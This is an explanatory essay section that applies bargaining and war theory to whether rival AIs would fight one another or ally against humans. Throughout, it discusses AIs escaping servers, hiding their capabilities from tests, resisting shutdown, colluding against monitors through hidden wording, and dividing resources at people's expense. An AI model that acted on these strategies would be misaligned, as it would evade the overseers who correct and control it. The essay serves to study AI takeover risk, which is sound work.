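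Some writers on LessWrong and related forums reject the question because they see no reason for AIs to be on one side and humans on the other. One argues from a simple model in which many agents have different long-term goals and all benefit from more power. Sooner or later, one agent becomes strong enough to remove another with little effort, so conflict is almost certain. In this model, humans are one more party with goals of their own, and would end up in one coalition or another like everyone else.

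A critic in the same discussion replied that two AIs need not have exactly opposite goals. If each AI rates a world it controls at 100, a world the other controls at 20, and a world in which humans have shut both down at zero, each would rather see the other win than see humans shut both down. The first writer answered that he had been imagining AIs so much more capable than people that humans could not shut them down. They disagreed largely because they had different periods in mind.

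The AI's choice also depends on the ratings in the example. If it would get nothing it valued from a world controlled by its rival, it would rate the two bad outcomes equally and have no reason to prefer the rival. If people would let it pursue part of its goal, it might do better by siding with them.

Others on these forums expect conflicts with AIs and humans on both sides. For instance, an AI might escape from an American company's servers and ally with North Korea, while other AIs helped the United States stop it. Countries and companies already compete, and any of them could gain by using an AI that had turned against someone else. The more divided people were, the more easily an AI could find human partners.

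The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AIs would not automatically unite against people. One of his readers compares AIs with clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they worked together, but do not because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as one group. Most conflicts are between countries, parties or families, with clever people on every side.

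One common objection to this is that groups can harm outsiders without being united. Humans fought one another while they were replacing the Neanderthals, and some may have allied with Neanderthals against other humans, but this did not save the Neanderthals. Another is that competitors often cooperate on a few matters that affect them all. Rival American companies pay taxes that fund the same army. AIs that disagreed about everything else might similarly agree that humans should not be able to switch them off.

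The comparison with clever people also fails because clever people face no danger that everyone else is spared. Humans can delete AIs or change their goals, which gives AIs a common interest that doesn't depend on solidarity or a shared niche. The view that there is no natural line between AIs and humans seems right about goals, since two AIs may differ from each other as much as either differs from a human. It is less convincing about power, which currently does divide the people who can shut AIs down from the AIs themselves.

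### During human control and after it

While people are in control, they hold the compute and can stop any AI they run, so they are the main threat to an AI that wants to do something they would forbid. Other AIs mostly affect it through people. A rival can win over its customers, report its misbehaviour, or do the job so much better that the developer retires it.

The party most dangerous to an AI can still be a poor target. Suppose people have a 40 per cent chance a year of shutting an AI down if it breaks their rules and a 2 per cent chance if it keeps them, while a rival has a 5 per cent chance of sabotaging it either way. People are the much greater danger if the AI breaks the rules, but the rival is the greater danger if it keeps them, even though people have the same power over it in both cases. Unless the AI's goal requires it to break the rules, keeping them is likely to be safer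 and take fewer resources than attacking anyone.

The balance changes if people begin to lose control. An AI that expected to escape human control soon could still be shut down if people discovered its plans in time, and people would have a reason to use the switch before it stopped working. As in the version of the duel where the button stops both opponents, whoever acts first has the advantage, and each side's fear of the other could make matters worse.

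If people had lost control completely and several powerful AIs remained, those AIs would probably be one another's main threats. They would hold most of the compute and could attack one another quickly, and people could no longer shut any of them down. Humans might then be a minor threat but still a tempting target if they held a lot of land, energy or materials that they could not defend.

If only one powerful AI remained, it would have no rivals except those that people might build. A. Nobody's argument is strongest in this case, but it does not show that the AI would have to kill anyone. If the AI took control of the chip factories and large data centres, people could survive without being able to build a competitor.

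## Would rival AIs fight, or divide the resources at humans' expense?

Even AIs that were one another's main threats would have a reason not to fight. If two AIs attacked each other's servers, both would lose machines and time, whoever won. They might do better to agree to divide the servers, and the agreement might also divide resources that belong to humans.

### Why rivals usually have a deal available

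In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why countries with rational leaders ever go to war. Suppose two players have 100 dollars to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each player 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth an average of 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30 dollars.

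Suppose player A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount c and B an amount d, measured as shares of the prize. A accepts any share above p − c, and B accepts any split that leaves A less than p + d. Since fighting costs both sides something, p − c is always lower than p + d, and any split between these limits is better for both than fighting. Both limits rise with p, so the stronger player can expect a larger share.

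Rivals can still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If both players are certain of victory, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars gives both that much. With these costs, no deal is possible once each player thinks its chance of winning is above 70 per cent. The players could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or by hiding a strength it plans to use. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

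Rivals may also agree on the odds but not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the 100-dollar game has an 80 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth 60 dollars. No split of the 100 dollars gives both players that much, so at least one of them always gains by attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but he thinks they leave less room for a deal.

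A rival that is growing stronger creates a commitment problem, because it cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose there are 100 dollars to divide this year and another 100 next year. A fight costs each side 20 dollars, and the winner of a fight this year gets the money from both years. The declining side would win 90 per cent of the time now but only 10 per cent of the time next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 160 dollars to it (0.9 × 200 − 20) and nothing to the rising side. Both would do better by splitting the money 85 to 15 each year, which would give the declining side 170 dollars and the rising side 30. But next year the rising side could expect 70 dollars from a fight, so it would not settle for 15. The most the declining side could get peacefully is 130 dollars, 100 this year and 30 next year, so it fights now even though both sides would prefer the 85 to 15 split.

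Fearon argues that rivals could avoid fighting even over a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a throne, by compensating each other or drawing lots. Powell (2006) argues that the real difficulty in these cases is commitment, because the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

### Are AIs more likely to fight one another or humans?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AIs that have roughly as much power as humans and goals that conflict with theirs. He argues that deals would fail unusually often. He considers only war between AIs and humans, but one can also check whether his reasons apply to two rival AIs.

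He expects AIs and humans to disagree about who would win. Scores on AI ability tests don't translate into odds of victory, no such war has ever happened, and researchers cannot read an AI's plans from its weights. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so feel certain they would win.

Two AIs would have no record of past wars to consult either. But they would work at similar speeds, and if both ran on openly published models, each could test the other's abilities on its own servers. AIs from rival companies would know less about each other and have the same reasons to bluff as governments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that bargaining fails in such cases because of the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not solve the problem by default.

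People's own precautions can give AIs a reason to hide their strength. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 100 units to the AI and that tests catch concealment three times in ten. Hiding its ability then brings the AI 70 units on average, so it benefits from hiding if the drawbacks are smaller than that, whether or not it means any harm. People who discover the concealment therefore learn nothing about its goals.

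Goldstein's second reason is that AIs may gain power quickly and in jumps, because more compute makes them more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may improve themselves. People resemble the declining side in the two-year example, because they are strong now and expect to become weaker. Two AIs that start out equally strong are in less danger of war. Suppose one of them expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. Fighting now is worth 80 dollars to each. If the rising AI gives up 85 of this year's 100 dollars, both do better than in a war, because the declining AI gets 85 dollars and the rising AI keeps 15 and can count on at least 70 next year. The danger is greatest when a party that is very strong today expects to become very weak. An AI that dominated its rivals would be in that position if one of them began to overtake it.

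Some bargains also change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and Goldstein expects compromise on such matters to be unusually hard.

Goldstein also asks whether a war would stay limited. Governments have often kept to unwritten limits, such as not using nuclear weapons, because each expected the other to respect them. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if neither holds back. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. AIs may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs, and many data centres are inside human cities. Two AIs would find it easier to think of a limit, such as leaving each other's backups alone.

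First-strike advantages may be larger between AIs, however, since an attack on software could be over before the victim responds. In a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first powerful AI could eliminate the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defence takes 3 and the second AI is 15 days behind, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the first wins easily.

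They think fast attacks are fairly likely, partly because attackers have the advantage in cyber conflicts when neither side spends much. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. Nine times in ten, the attacker has found a flaw that the defender has not repaired. The advantage may shift to the defender if both spend enough to find nearly all the flaws.

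Better reasoning would not remove every cause of war between AIs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining is a skill of its own, and lists incompatible commitments and different ideas of fairness among the causes of conflict. If two AIs each programmed themselves never to accept fewer than 60 of the same 100 servers, they would fight even if each could prove its commitment to the other.

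The model gives some reason to expect deals between AIs to hold more often than deals between AIs and humans, mainly because two AIs could understand each other better and neither would necessarily be in long-term decline. That expectation is weakest if attacks are fast and one AI has a long lead.

### How hostile AIs might combine

Some people hope to stay in control of powerful AIs by having them watch one another. AIs with different goals have no loyalty to each other, so each might gain by reporting the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that this would fail because the AIs would gain more by dividing the world among themselves.

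AIs might be able to collude without communicating. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices, and an AI that expected the others to join a conspiracy if and only if it did would have a reason to join. The post's author finds this plausible but doesn't think the argument depends on it. However, AIs that reason alike will choose alike only if their situations are alike, and an AI with twice as much compute as another is in a different situation.

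The AIs might instead read each other's code. An AI that could work out another's goals exactly would know whether to trust it. The two could then build a new AI that pursued both sets of goals and give it all their resources. Suppose one AI's goal is to prove theorems, the other's is to make staples, and each has 50 servers. An even fight that destroyed 20 of each AI's servers would leave each with 30 on average. The new AI could use 50 servers for each goal.

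The author argues that humans could not join this arrangement because they don't know how to write down their values precisely or check whether an AI shares them. One of the AIs could teach them, but it would then have to share the proceeds with humans too. If the parties divided everything equally, each AI's share would fall from a half to a third.

The post partly concedes a weakness in the plan. The AIs could not hand over their servers while people controlled them, so they would have to act against people first and divide the gains afterwards. Suppose they agree to split 100 servers equally, but one AI comes out of the struggle with 80 of them and an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight. Fighting is worth 60 servers to it, more than the 50 it promised to accept. The commitment problem therefore returns, and reading each other's code solves it only if each AI can prove that it will still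 be running the same code after the victory. Each might also sabotage the successor while they built it. The author expects AIs to manage this at least as well as governments manage treaties, and suggests that cryptography might help.

AIs forbidden to talk to each other could still hide messages in ordinary text, for example through small changes of wording. A commenter objects that companies can design software so that this hardly matters. A program might plan a patient's next five minutes of intensive care, forget everything, and then check a building's structure, without knowing who asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make conspiracy much harder, but companies also want agents that remember and work together. OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, though they were not rivals.

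The post's main argument is about the speed of negotiation. In its example, two hostile industrial nations want a small tribe's land, and a tribesman offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the nations' diplomats meet each other much more often than he meets either of them. They use his offer as a bargaining chip until both know about it, the other nation makes a better counter-offer, and the two settle at the tribe's expense. They don't need to like each other to do this. The tribesman loses because most of the negotiation happens while he is away.

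In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge also expects AIs to negotiate much faster with one another than with people. He suggests that they could send each other their internal states directly, monitor each other's thoughts and even merge, and that this might make them far better at cooperating than humans. None of this requires them to cooperate against humans, but people who still had to talk in words would find it hard to take part.

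### What rival empires did

The post compares AIs to colonial powers that hated each other but still cooperated to subjugate other peoples. A commenter replies that the powers mostly fought each other in a race for territory, and that local peoples took sides.

Rival powers have both fought each other and cooperated at the expense of others, and sometimes the same countries did both. In 1900 eight countries, including Russia and Japan, sent troops to China to defeat the Boxer uprising, and then made China pay them a huge indemnity. Four years later Russia and Japan fought each other over Korea and Manchuria. Much of the fighting took place in China, which was neutral. In 1884 and 1885 rival European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

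Rivalry between empires helped some weaker peoples while it lasted. In 1701 the Iroquois nations of north-eastern North America made peace with the French and kept their alliance with the English, and for decades both empires had reasons to court them. After the British conquered French Canada in 1760, their commander cut back the gifts native nations had come to expect. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because it was useful to Britain and France as a buffer between their colonies, but it gave up territory to each.

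The commenter also points out that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, whom English colonists and their native allies crushed in 1637, and suggests that the choice of allies mattered. But a past alliance can offer little protection. Cherokee warriors fought beside Andrew Jackson's troops in 1814, yet as president Jackson signed the 1830 law that led to the removal of most Cherokee from their land.

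These cases suggest that hostility between strong powers protects a weaker party only while each power needs something from that party that it could not get more easily by dealing with the other power. Humans have one advantage that colonised peoples lacked, because they own the machines that AIs run on. Colonised peoples did not own the Europeans' ships and could not stop them from sailing.

### Would some AIs take the humans' side?

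The same commenter argues, more hopefully, that AIs that cared even partly about people could unite around that shared concern, while AIs with random goals would have nothing in common. The AIs that cared nothing for people might then form their own alliance, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, but it would probably break up if they won.

The Second World War is an awkward example, because the Soviet Union fought on the same side as Britain and the United States without sharing their values. But Walt's theory suggests that even AIs that didn't care about humans might side with them against an AI that threatened everyone.

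Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to want many AIs. Suppose each powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes over, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them should share humanity's values. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

This calculation assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. If all 20 came from one lineage with the same flaw in its training, they would all be aligned or all misaligned, and the chance that any were aligned would be 10 per cent again. Even if two of the 20 were friendly, they would need enough power to affect the outcome. People would also have to identify them, and every misaligned AI would have a reason to claim to be friendly.

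Mohseni raises another problem, which affects AIs that do care about people. If several of them want people to be well off, a gift from one satisfies the rest, so each would prefer that another give. In his model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The most generous AIs therefore fall behind the others if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep.

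### Who gets left out of a three-way deal

Suppose any two of three parties, two AIs and humanity, could overpower the third and divide 100 units of resources. If the AIs agree to take 50 each, people can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The AI left out can then offer people 50. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the others a better deal, so no division is stable, and people should be able to get a good share in return for their support. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence in international coalitions this way.

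If the AIs can make and enforce deals in seconds, however, they may divide all the resources before people can make a counter-offer. People would also need to give the AI that receives their offer a reason to believe it.

Whether people benefit from the AIs' rivalry also depends on relative strength. If one AI could defeat the other AI and humanity together, it would have no reason to bargain for anyone's support, and people could only hope that it cared about them. If the AIs were evenly matched and people were too weak to tip the balance, both AIs could ignore them. Similarly, the weakest shooter in the three-way duel benefits from the others' rivalry only if he shoots well enough to threaten whoever is left.

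Under Mohseni's limit, competition between AIs for human help can raise people's share to no more than 1 − θ, the part of the AIs' output that depends on people. The AIs might bid less than that, since pricing agents based on language models have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### The costs of a lasting rivalry

If the AIs kept fighting, people might become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of their conflict. Fearon's model shows why the AIs might not prevent this. Suppose that in a fight over 100 units, each AI would lose 20 and people would lose 50, because the AIs would attack power grids that hospitals depend on. AIs that cared nothing for people would consider only their own losses when deciding whether to accept a deal, so the additional 50 would not make peace more attractive to them.

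Even peaceful competition could hurt people by putting any AI that spent resources on them at a disadvantage. Dan Hendrycks made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies to hand more and more work to AIs because their competitors do, and the AIs that spread furthest to be those that are good at deceiving people and gaining power. He compares this to the advantage that a business able to steal trade secrets without getting caught has over one that refuses on principle. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that increases AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI would count as selfish if it helped people build a more intelligent successor that they understood less well, even if it was only doing what they had asked.

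Suppose one AI reinvests all its income and grows by 50 per cent a year, while another gives part of its income to people and grows by 40 per cent. If they start with equal resources, the second AI has a third of the combined total after ten years and a fifth after twenty. But after ten years it is also about 29 times its original size, so if it still gives away the same fraction of its income, people receive about 29 times as much from it. People would still lose out if, as Noah Smith warned, they had to bid against AIs for something that does not grow, such as land.

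Millidge asks whether such competition would also destroy everything valuable in the AIs themselves. He takes the worry from the essayist Scott Alexander, who argued that competitors under enough pressure give up whatever does not help them compete. On this view, AIs would lose any goal their developers gave them unless it served growth, and the survivors would be much the same.

Millidge's first reply is that fierce competition in nature has produced enormous variety, even among the plankton of Hutchinson's paradox. When one species becomes very common, others do better by specialising against it, and no organism has enough energy to be good at everything. This is evidence that competition need not make competitors identical, but AIs could vary without any of them valuing anything people care about.

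His second reply is that human kindness and friendship evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Anger and envy are useful too, because they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. AIs under the same kind of pressure might develop similar traits, provided that several of them have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated and gain from trade.

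Suppose two traders each earn 3 units a day by dealing honestly. If one cheats, it earns 5 units that day but only 1 unit a day afterwards, because the other no longer trusts it. Over ten days, a trader earns 30 units by being honest and 14 by cheating on the first day. But if it is so powerful that the other must keep trading on the same terms, it can cheat every day and earn 50, so it has no incentive to be honest. Humans might be in the weaker trader's position, since they would often have less power than an AI and be slower to notice that it had cheated them.

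Several people who commented on the talk accepted that AIs might cooperate but doubted that this would help humans. One distinguished between caring about a friend for her own sake and helping her for one's own benefit. An AI that cooperated only for its own benefit could stop if circumstances changed. Another pointed out that companies also make agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. A third mentioned how humans have treated other species. Millidge agreed that AIs' cooperation need not include humans. He claims only that competition can produce good values, as he says it did in human evolution.

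### Which conditions decide the matter

The ability to verify promises makes war between AIs less likely, which spares people the damage, but it also makes it easier for AIs to ally against people. How people fare depends on whether they can take part in the deal and whether they have anything to offer. The table shows the likely results among several AIs of similar strength that care nothing for people.

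| Who can verify promises | People can still offer or withhold something the AIs need | People have nothing the AIs need and no way to hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AIs, among themselves | AIs combine and pay people as little as they can | AIs divide the resources and leave people out |
| AIs and people alike | People can join a deal and play one AI off against another | AIs can trust people but gain nothing by including them |
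| Nobody | AIs compete for human help, with a risk of war | AIs may fight, and people suffer the damage |

Only the middle row of the first column is clearly good for people. Two of the remedies in the literature would make different rows more likely. Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. But AIs that could not understand one another would also misjudge one another's strength more often, which makes war between them more likely.

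Mohseni recommends making AIs' promises binding while people can still halt the development of more independent AIs. An AI that could prove it would keep its promises would have a reason to accept, because people who trusted it would have less reason to stop it. People would find it much harder to get the same arrangement later, because the terms would reflect the AI's greater power. Nobody yet knows how to bind an AI that may later be clever enough to escape enforcement.
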